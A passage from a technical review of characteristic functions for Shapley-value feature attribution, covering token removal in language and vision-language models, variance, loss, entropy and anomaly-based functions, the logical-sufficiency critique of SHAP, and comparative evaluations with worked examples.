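MCal fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected output for a blanked-out input predicts the class that the original model gives the complete input. It is therefore a very small surrogate that receives only the original model's output, not the remaining features. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

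Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between how often the model predicts each class with and without blanking. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Retraining the models on blanked-out inputs left a bias below 0.03 on three sets of medical images and below 0.01 on three medical tables, but about 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions. They report that MCal was often better than retraining, though retraining did better on the brain scans.

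But a low value on this measure is not always desirable. A model might reasonably predict the most common diagnosis when most of the evidence is missing. That would change how often it predicts each class, which would register as bias on this measure. Even a perfect conditional characteristic function could therefore appear biased.

### Removing words and image regions

A language model can process prompts of different lengths, so it seems to accept partial input without special training. Its features are usually tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes as single units. To remove a token, developers may delete it, replace it with a placeholder, or block the other tokens from attending to it.

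Deletion can change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of deleting the "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0". TabSHAP therefore removes the whole field, including its label. Deleting a token also changes the position of every later token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations therefore use placeholders, which keep the length of the text stable.

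Deletion is easier to defend when the shortened prompt is one that people might write. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, used 100 adjectives in the instructions to a language model as the players, with v(S) = 1 if the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and 0 otherwise. Rankings of the adjectives by influence correlated at 0.44 between two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-4o-mini, and close to zero between models from different developers. For gpt-4o-mini, "academic" scored −0.006 at the start of the prompt and +0.009 at the end. The scores are small, and Malmqvist estimated 100 of them per question from only 200 sampled coalitions, so some of the sign changes may be noise. Still, an adjective's score applies to a particular model and prompt layout and is not a general property of the word.

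Researchers disagree about whether a placeholder can stand in for a missing word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, turning "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and argues that this removes the word's meaning without creating an unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim only for diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens and so have seen the mask token in many positions. Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token and, according to the paper, have never learned to treat a zero or a padding token as missing information. The second position seems better supported, because a placeholder has no neutral meaning unless the model has learned one in training.

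Blocking attention avoids placeholders, but it has to happen before the tokens exchange information. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) used models that judge sentiment from speech, video and text to compare two ways of removing the word that had most affected each utterance's classification. One deleted the word and encoded the shortened sentence again, while the other encoded the full sentence and masked the word afterwards. In 728 comparisons, the two procedures agreed moderately on the intensity of the sentiment but only weakly on the class probabilities. Part of the difference comes from the shift in positions after a deletion. The rest includes traces of the masked word, which the encoder had already mixed into the representations of neighbouring words.

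A convolutional network processes a continuous grid of pixels, so it needs a value in every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, so a developer can discard some tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of images that transformers still classify correctly without some of their patches, but that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassifies when masked. The paper concludes that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias.

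Sridhar and colleagues found that their linear correction often left less bias than a vision transformer modified to accept attention masks. They also tested XGBoost, a decision-tree method that can process missing values without replacing them. On two of the three medical tables, leaving the values missing produced more bias than filling in averages. Accepting missing values directly helps little if the model was not trained on data with missing values.

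Models that read both text and pictures often need a different procedure for each. For instance, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs the selected regions of a picture and encodes it again, but replaces question tokens with padding. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six ways to remove picture tokens from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on 100 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. They removed the whole picture with each method and measured the KL divergence between the resulting answer and the answer to the question alone. Lower values are better:

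| Way of removing the picture | Divergence from the text-only answer |
|---|---|
| Blocking attention | 0.37 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 |
| Padding-token embedding | 1.45 |
| Black picture | 2.72 |
| Blurred picture | 3.14 |
| Grey picture | 3.27 |

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Blocking attention comes closest by far. Black, grey and blurred pictures do worst, perhaps because the model processes them as pictures of something rather than as missing input.

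Another option is to define v without removing anything. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) build three characteristic functions from attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on each other token. They multiply each weight by the slope of the output with respect to it, set negative slopes to zero, and average over the whole network. The first function sums these products for attention from a special classification token to the coalition's members. The second sums the products in both directions for every pair of members, and the third sums only the larger of the two for each pair. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

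In the first function, a token adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value is just its own product, and that product can be used without any Shapley calculation. On three text classification datasets, this version still performed about as well as SHAP, allowing for uncertainty. Versions that used the raw attention weights without slopes performed much worse. None of the three functions makes the full coalition's worth equal to the prediction, so the scores add up to a quantity of attention, not to anything the model predicts.

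### When the output is random

Language models usually draw each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If v(S) depends on a generated answer, v is random too. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which Shapley axioms still hold in that case.

In their example, a prompt lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the most likely disease. Each symptom is a feature, and v(S) measures how similar the answer based on the symptoms in S is to the answer based on all of them. With two symptoms, a and b, the scores are

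φ_a = ½ [ v({a}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({a, b}) − v({b}) ]

φ_b = ½ [ v({b}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({a, b}) − v({a}) ]

The scores should sum to v({a, b}) − v(∅), because v({a}) and v({b}) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But if the program queries the model again for each term, it might get 0.8 for v({a}) the first time and 0.7 the second. The two values then do not cancel, and the sum is off by 0.05. Averaging several answers for each term reduces such errors but may not eliminate them.

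Naudot and colleagues prove that symmetry still holds, and that a feature still scores zero if adding it never changes any observed value (the null-player property). They acknowledge that this condition may rarely hold in practice. With random answers, even a symptom that the model ignores will usually appear to change something, and its score will then be only noise.

The remedy is to query the model once per coalition, store the result, and reuse it wherever that coalition appears. This fixes v, so all the axioms hold again. It also saves time, since ten symptoms then require 1,024 queries instead of 10,240. However, users may think the model is more consistent than it is. Repeating the whole calculation with new answers would show how much the scores vary, but each repetition requires as many queries as the first calculation.

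Naudot and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. One removes each symptom once from the full list. The other slides a window along the list, computes Shapley values for the symptoms inside it while keeping all the others, and averages the results. The second shortcut violates efficiency and symmetry. Their proof uses a four-player game in which the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} are each worth 1, all four players together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth nothing. The local scores in the proof are not the ones their algorithm gives, which are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 with a window of two. The conclusion is still correct, because the algorithm's scores add up to 3.25 instead of 2, and a and c get different scores although they play identical roles.

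In an experiment with gpt-4.1-mini and lists of four to ten symptoms, scores from stored answers were closer to the ordinary Shapley values than scores from the shortcuts were. But the ordinary values came from fresh random answers, so even a perfect method could not have matched them exactly.

*MaxShapley* (2025) removes most of the randomness when dividing credit among the sources behind an AI-written search answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A fixed formula then gives the worth of every coalition of sources, with no further queries. On two of three question sets, KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to match MaxShapley's ranking quality. However, MaxShapley's scores show how well the sources support the existing answer, rather than what the search engine would have written with fewer sources.

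### How much vision-language models rely on text alone

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture without using the picture. Asked about the colour of a banana that is visibly not yellow, for example, it may still answer "yellow". In November 2026, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues published a characteristic function that measures this. Let p_text be the model's distribution over the possible answers when it sees only the text, and let p_S be its distribution when it sees only the question tokens and picture regions in S. Then

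v(S) = KL( p_text ‖ p_∅ ) − KL( p_text ‖ p_S )

A coalition has positive worth if it moves the answer towards the text-only answer and negative worth if it moves the answer away. The instructions about the answer format are always present and are not players. Blocking attention to a player removes it.

Suppose a model has to judge whether a statement about a picture is true, and treat the statement and the picture as one player each. From the text alone, the model gives "true" a probability of 90%. It can only guess if either the statement or both players are missing:

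| Players present | Probability of "true" | Divergence from text-only answer | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 0.37 | 0 |
| statement | 90% | 0 | 0.37 |
| picture | 50% | 0.37 | 0 |
| both | 10% | 1.76 | −1.39 |

The Shapley values are −0.51 for the statement and −0.88 for the picture. The statement alone moves the model towards the text-only answer, but its score is negative because it also determines what the model must check in the picture. A negative text score therefore does not mean that the words alone move the model away from the text-only answer.

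Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the scores into one number per answer, the language prior bias (LPB). LPB is the average score of the question tokens, minus a smoothed amount if the picture regions, on average, push the model away from the text-only answer. A high LPB means the answer relied heavily on text.

Nine models gave 7,578 answers on a benchmark of pictures that contradict common sense. Accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB to 15% in the tenth with the highest. When a wrong answer was paired with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher LPB 83.5% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average LPB was −0.678 for right answers and +0.046 for wrong ones.

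Much of this result follows from the design of the benchmark. There are only two possible answers, and the text-only answer is usually wrong, so a model that moves far enough away from it is nearly always right. On two ordinary sets of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers had a higher LPB than its right ones only 63% and 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers expected a weaker result there, because models also make errors for other reasons. They also warn that a high LPB is appropriate when a question doesn't need the picture, such as one about the usual colour of stop signs.

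The method used to remove tokens affects the average LPB more than it affects how answers rank by LPB. Across the six methods compared, the average ranged from −0.33 with blocked attention to −0.61 with average embeddings, but every method ranked the answers in nearly the same order as blocked attention. For wrong answers, the average was +0.18 with blocked attention and −0.15 with average embeddings or black pictures, so someone who used the sign to judge whether the model had followed the text would reach opposite conclusions depending on the method. The averages also can't be compared between models, because their scale depends on each model's own text-only answers.

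Computing the scores with KernelSHAP and 1,500 coalitions took about 23 seconds per answer. The researchers therefore trained a network called Seq2SHAP, which adapts FastSHAP to inputs of varying length. It takes the vision-language model's internal activations as input and predicts all the Shapley values in 0.13 seconds. On two benchmarks, its LPB had a correlation of about 0.99 with the LPB from KernelSHAP.

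LPB can also serve as a training signal because it requires no correct answers. Adding it to the fine-tuning objective for eight models raised their accuracy on the common-sense benchmark by an average of 4.5 percentage points over the same fine-tuning without it, and seven of the eight improved. The fine-tuning used ordinary photographs from another dataset, so the gain is good evidence that the models can learn something from the score.

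A second application is harder to assess. The researchers took 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered wrongly and searched for an instruction that lowered LPB on each one. This corrected 113 answers (30%), compared with 7 for a fixed neutral instruction. But each question had only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrected it. The search left out questions the model had already answered correctly, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers the same procedure would have made wrong.

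## Measuring something other than the expected prediction

Most of the characteristic functions described so far assign the model's prediction to the full coalition, so the Shapley values divide a prediction among the features. A developer can instead divide another quantity, such as the model's accuracy or uncertainty, and each score then measures a feature's contribution to that quantity. For example, the vision-language measure in the last section divided a model's movement towards its text-only answer.

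### Fit, variance and loss

Statisticians have long used Shapley values to divide a regression's goodness of fit:

v(S) = R²_S

Here R²_S is the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains when it uses only the predictors in S. The Shapley values measure how much each predictor contributes to the fit. Suppose two predictors, x₁ and x₂, have standard normal distributions and a correlation of 0.8, and the real outcome is x₁ plus independent noise with a variance of 1. A regression on x₁ explains 50% of the variance, one on x₂ explains 32%, and one on both explains 50%. The Shapley values are 34% for x₁ and 16% for x₂. They sum to 50% because the noise causes the other half of the variance.

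In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed dividing the variance of a model's output instead:

v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] )

The inner term, the conditional expectation, is the best guess at the output given the features in S. Its variance measures how much that guess changes from case to case, so the scores show which features account for the differences between predictions across a whole population. For the model f = x₁, the coalitions {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} are each worth 1, and {x₂} is worth 0.64. The score is 0.68 for x₁ and 0.32 for x₂, although the model does not use x₂. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls such credit for proxies undesirable. This credit has the same source as the credit that unused features get from the conditional characteristic function.

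*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) points out that no feature can get a negative score, because learning one more feature never reduces the variance that the best guess explains. The function also works when some combinations of inputs are impossible. But the scores don't show the direction of a feature's effect, such as whether a high income raises or lowers a loan applicant's score.

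A second function leads to the same Shapley values:

v(S) = E[ Var( f(X) | X_rest ) ]

This function measures the average uncertainty about the output that remains when all features except those in S are known. In the example, {x₁} is now worth 0.36 and {x₂} is worth 0, but the scores are still 0.68 and 0.32. This follows from the earlier result about complements, because the difference in worth between a coalition and its complement is the same for both functions.

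Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, connect Owen's population-wide scores to explanations of single cases through a squared function:

v(S) = ( E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] − E[ f(X) ] )²

Averaging this over all inputs gives Owen's function. For the input (1, −1), the ordinary conditional scores are 1.4 for x₁ and −0.4 for x₂, because the expected output is low when x₂ = −1. The squared function gives 0.68 and 0.32, which measure how far each feature moves the guess from the average in either direction. Borgonovo and colleagues use insurance to show that the features that matter most for one customer's premium can differ from those that matter most across the insurer's whole portfolio.

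A feature that changes the predictions a great deal does not necessarily make them more accurate. To measure accuracy, v can be the reduction in expected loss, where the loss L is a penalty for wrong predictions:

v(S) = E[ L(Y, f_∅) ] − E[ L(Y, f_S(X_S)) ]

Y is the real outcome, and f_S(X_S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The developer still has to decide how to fill in the missing ones. Suppose the model is f = x₁ but the real outcome is x₂ plus noise, and the loss is the squared error:

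| What v measures | v({x₁}) | v({x₂}) | v({x₁, x₂}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Reduction in loss, conditional averages | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Reduction in loss, marginal averages | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With conditional averages, someone who knows only x₂ expects the model to output 0.8x₂, which is close to the real outcome. Learning x₁ then makes the prediction worse, so x₁ scores only 0.12 although it is the only feature the model uses. That low score would help a developer find the cause of the model's errors, whereas the marginal version doesn't show that the model uses the wrong feature.

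In the conditional version, x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known, so hiding it from the full coalition would not increase the loss. x₂ still scores 0.48 because it adds 0.96 to the value of the empty coalition. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have no effect on the full model's expected loss and still contribute to smaller coalitions.

### Uncertainty

A classifier that outputs probabilities also has a degree of certainty, which the developer can measure with entropy:

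v(S) = −Σ p_S(y) × log₂ p_S(y)

Here p_S(y) is the probability of class y when only the features in S are known, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, entropy is 1 bit when each has probability 50% and 0 bits when one has probability 100%. The scores show which features make the prediction for one case more or less certain.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having a disease. One test result alone would raise the chance to 90%, a second alone would lower it to 10%, and the two together leave it at 50%. The usual Shapley values are +40 and −40 percentage points. If the characteristic function is instead the entropy of the prediction, its value is 1 bit with neither test or both, and 0.47 bits with either test alone. Each test removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty if it comes first and adds 0.53 bits if it comes second, so both have Shapley values of zero. A doctor could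 misread these zeros as showing that the tests are uninformative, when in fact they conflict.

### Anomaly scores

Anomaly detectors give each case a score e(x) that is high when the case looks unusual. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, argue that the usual characteristic functions suit such scores badly. A good baseline would have to depend on both the case and the coalition. Conditional averages require the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, and it is unrealistic to estimate this when the known values are themselves abnormal. They propose

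v(S) = min e(y), over all inputs y near x that have the same values as x for the features in S

The value of a feature set S is the lowest anomaly score the case could have if its features outside S changed slightly. It measures how abnormal the features in S alone make the case.

For three sensors that normally agree, an anomaly score could be the sum of their squared distances from their average. Readings of 5, 5 and 8 would then score 6. A group of sensors can be valued at the lowest score possible when each of the other readings may change by up to 3. Any single sensor is worth 0, because the other two could match it. The first two together are also worth 0, but the third with either of the others is worth 4.5. The Shapley values are 1.25, 1.25 and 3.5, so the third sensor accounts for most of the score.

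With a baseline of zero for all sensors, the scores are −5, −5 and 16. The third sensor still ranks first, but the scores are harder to interpret because the replacement values create new anomalies. For instance, the combination 5, 0, 0 has an anomaly score of 16.7, nearly three times that of the real case.

Finding the minimum for every coalition is slow, so Takeishi and Kawahara search for a nearby local minimum only for the empty coalition and for each single feature, then average these solutions to approximate those for larger coalitions. They tested the method on six datasets with four detectors each. In each trial they disturbed one feature of a normal case, by one to two standard deviations if it was numerical, and checked how highly each method ranked that feature. Their method did better than Kernel SHAP with cluster centres as background data in 22 of the 24 combinations of dataset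 and detector. Against Kernel SHAP with the case's nearest neighbours as background data, it did better in 15 and tied in 2.

The results for real anomalies were less clear. Across 16 combinations of dataset and detector, the method did better than Integrated Gradients in seven, worse in seven and equally well in two. Nobody knew which features had caused these anomalies, so the researchers took the right answer to be the feature that differed most between the normal and anomalous groups. This is a weak standard because anomalies in the same group can have different causes.

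### A function that requires a guarantee

Létoffé and colleagues also replace the average with a worst case. In 2024 they proposed a characteristic function that takes only two values:

v(S) = 1 if every input that shares x's values for the features in S gets the same prediction as x, and 0 otherwise

"Every input" means every combination of feature values, however unlikely. A coalition is worth 1 if knowing its feature values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Adding features cannot undo a guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. A feature's Shapley value is then the share of orderings in which adding it completes the guarantee. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, scoring each voter by the share of orderings in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

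The proposal grew out of examples in which the usual scores seemed plainly wrong. One is a regression tree with two features that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Setting x₁ to 1 guarantees a prediction of 1, whatever the value of x₂. But the average-based scores give x₁ no credit at all:

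| Characteristic function | v(∅) | v({x₁}) | v({x₂}) | v({x₁, x₂}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 3/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Logical | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With averages, x₁ adds 1/4 if it comes first and subtracts 1/4 if it comes second, so it scores 0. x₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 1/4. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional functions agree and switching between them does not help. A baseline of (0, 0) does not help either, since it gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 1.

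The score is exactly zero only because the outputs were carefully chosen. If the tree predicted −1 for the input (0, 0), x₁ would score 0.06 and x₂ would score 0.31. The ranking would stay the same, so the example is not just a numerical coincidence.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar cases for classifiers and for models with continuous features. One of the cases is a model whose output is continuous, so the problem is not limited to crude trees. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) had proved that one can construct such cases with any number of yes-or-no features above a minimum of two or three. The proofs establish that the cases exist, but not how often they occur in models that people use.

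The researchers' diagnosis changed. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count. By 2024, Létoffé and colleagues attributed the problem entirely to the characteristic function and kept the Shapley value.

### The properties they require

The argument uses a strict definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient coalition, meaning one that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature left it. In the tree, the only minimal sufficient coalition is {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues require four properties of v:

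- Weak value independence: giving every output a new, distinct label does not change the scores.
- Strong value independence: the scores also stay the same if the new labels merge some outputs, as long as the explained output remains distinct from the rest.
- Compliance with relevance: a feature scores zero if it is irrelevant, and only then.
- Numerical neutrality: v works for outputs that are not numbers, such as "cat" and "dog".

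The logical function has all four. The average-based functions fail the first three and can handle unordered classes only if the developer turns them into numbers or explains a class probability instead.

These properties make sense for classes, because an explanation should not change if someone renumbers "cat" from 1 to 7. They are much harder to accept for regression. If the tree's outputs for x₁ = 0 changed from −1/2 and 3/2 to −500 and 1,500, value independence would require the scores to stay the same, although x₁ would make a far larger difference. The third property also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it builds sufficiency into the meaning of a correct score. Létoffé and colleagues say they chose the properties to address the failures they had found.

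For regression, the function needs a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. The 2024 paper sets it at 0.5 for this tree. The prediction of 3/2 is exactly 0.5 away from 1, so the two count as the same. Knowing x₂ = 1 therefore also guarantees the same output, and the two features score 1/2 each, even though the paper treats x₁ as the only relevant feature. The 2026 paper requires the outputs to be equal, which gives the intended scores of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

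Létoffé and colleagues prove that the logical scores, which are Shapley values, stay the same if a coalition is instead worth 1 when changing only its features can change the prediction. The same scores therefore describe both which features keep a prediction in place and which could change it. This result, like the one for the two variance functions, depends on the relation between a coalition and its complement.

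### Comparing nuSHAP with SHAP

For many models, checking whether a coalition guarantees the prediction over the whole input space takes too long to be practical. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore introduces nuSHAP, a program that checks only a sample of inputs. A coalition is worth 1 if every sampled input that matches x on the coalition's features gets the same prediction as x. The program estimates the Shapley values by permutation sampling. The researchers describe the resulting explanations as accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model, because there may be counterexamples outside the sample.

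They compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets and five kinds of model, and reported the same experiment again in 2026. They explained 50 predictions for each of the ten tabular datasets and 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both programs used the same sample of inputs, which SHAP had generated.

To compare the two rankings of features, the researchers used rank-biased overlap. This measure takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in first place, in the top two, and so on down to the top five. First place has a weight of 1/2, the top two a weight of 1/4, and each further step half the weight of the one before. The table shows the average overlap. SHAP scores can be negative and nuSHAP scores cannot, so the researchers also ranked the SHAP scores by absolute value. The last column is the average overlap that two random rankings would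 have:

| Dataset (features) | Model | SHAP scores | Absolute SHAP scores | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 (6) | decision tree | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Corral (6) | logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Spambase (57) | nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Adult (14) | logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Connect-4 (42) | nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
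| Spectf (44) | nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DNA (180) | boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Clean1 (166) | boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Coil2000 (85) | boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST (784) | convolutional network | 0.0 | 0.0 | below 0.01 |

Létoffé and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results fits MNIST, and perhaps coil2000, but not the whole table. On every tabular dataset, the overlap was higher than random rankings would give. The average of 0.84 on iris is possible only if the programs agreed on the most important feature in about four cases out of five.

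The overlap measure also makes the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because even identical rankings score below 1. The weights for the top five places add up to only 0.97, and those for the four features of iris add up to 0.94. The 2025 paper describes it as surprising that the overlap never reached 1, but the highest overlaps are 0.94 on iris and 0.97 on mux6 and corral, so some of the rankings were probably identical.

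The low overlaps on large datasets are harder to interpret because the two programs differ in both their characteristic functions and their estimation errors. For MNIST, nuSHAP also had to evaluate coalitions drawn from 784 pixels using about 2,900 inputs. Comparing exact scores would isolate the effect of the characteristic function, but this is feasible only for small models.

The experiment cannot show which ranking is better because it has no independent standard for the right answer. The 2025 paper states that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, and concludes from the low overlaps that SHAP misled in almost all the tests. But the researchers define a misleading score as one that conflicts with relevance. By the same reasoning, someone who wanted to know average effects could use the table to argue that nuSHAP misled.

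### Sufficiency and average effect

SHAP's developers do not seem to have published a reply that deals with the regression tree. Létoffé and colleagues quote Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who in 2025 acknowledged SHAP's limitations but defended it by pointing to its wide use and the discoveries it had supported. Létoffé and colleagues rightly answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, but there are better defences of the average-based scores.

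One is that a score of zero does not mean a feature has no effect. *Null importance* points out that contributions can cancel, and that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of v. Splitting the tree's average-based scores by baseline shows the cancellation:

| Compared with | Prediction there | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −0.5 | 0 |
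| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average | 3/4 | 0 | 0.25 |

x₁ raises the prediction relative to one alternative and lowers it relative to another. A user who saw all four rows would not conclude that x₁ was unimportant. Still, most users see only the last row, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper had encouraged them to read a zero as no contribution. The critics are therefore right that the score can mislead people, even if the calculation is correct.

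The two functions also explain different things. The average-based function explains why the prediction is 1 when the average is 3/4. Feature x₂ is relevant to that difference because someone who learned only that x₂ = 1 would raise their guess from 3/4 to 5/4. The logical function explains what keeps the prediction at 1, and x₂ plays no part in that.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They grant that the two kinds of importance cannot in general be related, and that one might not consider this a problem in itself. They answer with adversarial examples, altered inputs that change the prediction. An irrelevant feature never has to change to produce one, so they argue that it should get no importance. But they also prove that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example exactly when it is relevant. The argument therefore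 makes their definition easier to understand but does not independently support it. It is most persuasive for a user who wants to know which features to change, such as a rejected loan applicant.

The logical function ignores the size of effects, which is its main weakness. In the lender's linear formula for income, savings and missed payments, knowing any two features still leaves the third able to change the score, so only the full coalition guarantees the exact result. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of 1/3, whatever the coefficients, as long as none is zero. Allowing a tolerance around the exact result helps only if it is wide enough to make some features unnecessary.

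The function works better for approval decisions. In the earlier example with a threshold of 480, the smallest coalition that guaranteed approval was the applicant's income and missed payment. These two features score 1/2 each, and savings scores 0. But the missed payment counts against the applicant, and its score is positive only because knowing about one missed payment rules out two or more. Logical scores have no sign, so a reader cannot tell which features helped the applicant and which hurt too little to prevent approval.

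The guarantee also depends on inputs that may never occur. In the same example, if only real applicants counted and none with that income had missed more than one payment, income alone would be enough, and the scores would change to 1 for income and 0 for the missed payment. This is again a choice between ignoring and respecting the dependence between features. For f = x₁ with two features that are always equal, the logical scores are 1 and 0 over all possible inputs, but 1/2 each over the inputs that really occur. Because one counterexample is enough to remove a guarantee, a single absurd combination of values can remove one that holds for every real case.

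The exact scores can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for some families of logical circuits for which average-based scores are easy to compute.

They also propose a softer function that avoids several of these problems:

v(S) = P( the prediction stays the same | X_S = x_S )

For the regression tree, the four coalitions are worth 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1, so x₁ gets a score of 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. This function still does not measure how much the output changes, but a rare counterexample now lowers a coalition's worth only slightly. Developers can compute it by giving the existing SHAP software a model that outputs 1 when the prediction matches the one being explained and 0 otherwise.

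Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees that had served as examples of SHAP's failures. For 43 of the 112 possible inputs, standard SHAP gave some irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one. This never happened with the softer function, but the function is not guaranteed to prevent such failures in general. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, explaining a prediction of 1 with this function is the same as using the average prediction, so the failures that Huang and Marques-Silva constructed for such classifiers can still occur.

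## Measured effects on explanations and on the people who use them

Worked examples can show that two characteristic functions give different scores. In April 2026, Inês Oliveira e Silva and co-workers at the University of Porto and Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, tested whether the difference matters to people who have to make decisions, which a worked example cannot show. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, they compared eight characteristic functions, first with automatic measures and then with 37 people who completed 3,735 case reviews.

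### Eight functions and one estimator design

Six of the functions fill in missing features in ways already described. Two use a baseline, either zeros or each feature's average. One draws missing values uniformly from each feature's range. Two are marginal functions, one drawing the missing features together and the other separately. The sixth is a conditional function that favours background rows resembling the case.

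The counterfactual function takes missing values from altered versions of the case that give a different prediction. The last, which the paper calls "filtered conditional", uses only background rows whose predictions fall within a chosen range. Despite its name, it is closer to a marginal function with a selected comparison group, such as approved loan applicants, because it does not condition on the known features. The researchers left out causal functions because they need strong causal assumptions and are too slow for live fraud checks.

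The tests covered five datasets, on maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and Feedzai's own card payments. The researchers trained a logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees on each one.

The researchers trained a separate neural network for each characteristic function, with the same design and training procedure, so only the treatment of missing features changed. If they had used a different algorithm for each function, differences between the algorithms could have been mistaken for differences between the functions. Like FastSHAP, each network outputs all the scores for a case at once.

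### Automatic measures

Researchers usually judge explanations with tests that need no human participants. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used several:

- Deletion removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. A lower result is better.
- Insertion adds them back in the same order and measures how quickly the model becomes confident. A higher result is better.
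- Sparsity measures how far the scores concentrate on a few features.
- Sensitivity measures how much the scores change after a small change to the input, relative to the change in the output.

In the table, the sparsity and sensitivity columns give average ranks among the eight functions, where 1 is best. The last column shows how often the network agreed with a long KernelSHAP run about the most important feature:

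| Characteristic function | Deletion | Insertion | Sparsity rank | Sensitivity rank | Top feature recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 90% |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 4.39 | 5.21 | 83% |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 5.25 | 2.81 | 86% |
| Marginal, drawn together | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.40 | 3.66 | 80% |
| Marginal, drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.98 | 3.51 | 82% |
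| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 5.68 | 4.73 | 63% |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 5.17 | 5.21 | 53% |
| Filtered | 0.18 | 0.95 | 2.15 | 6.77 | 90% |

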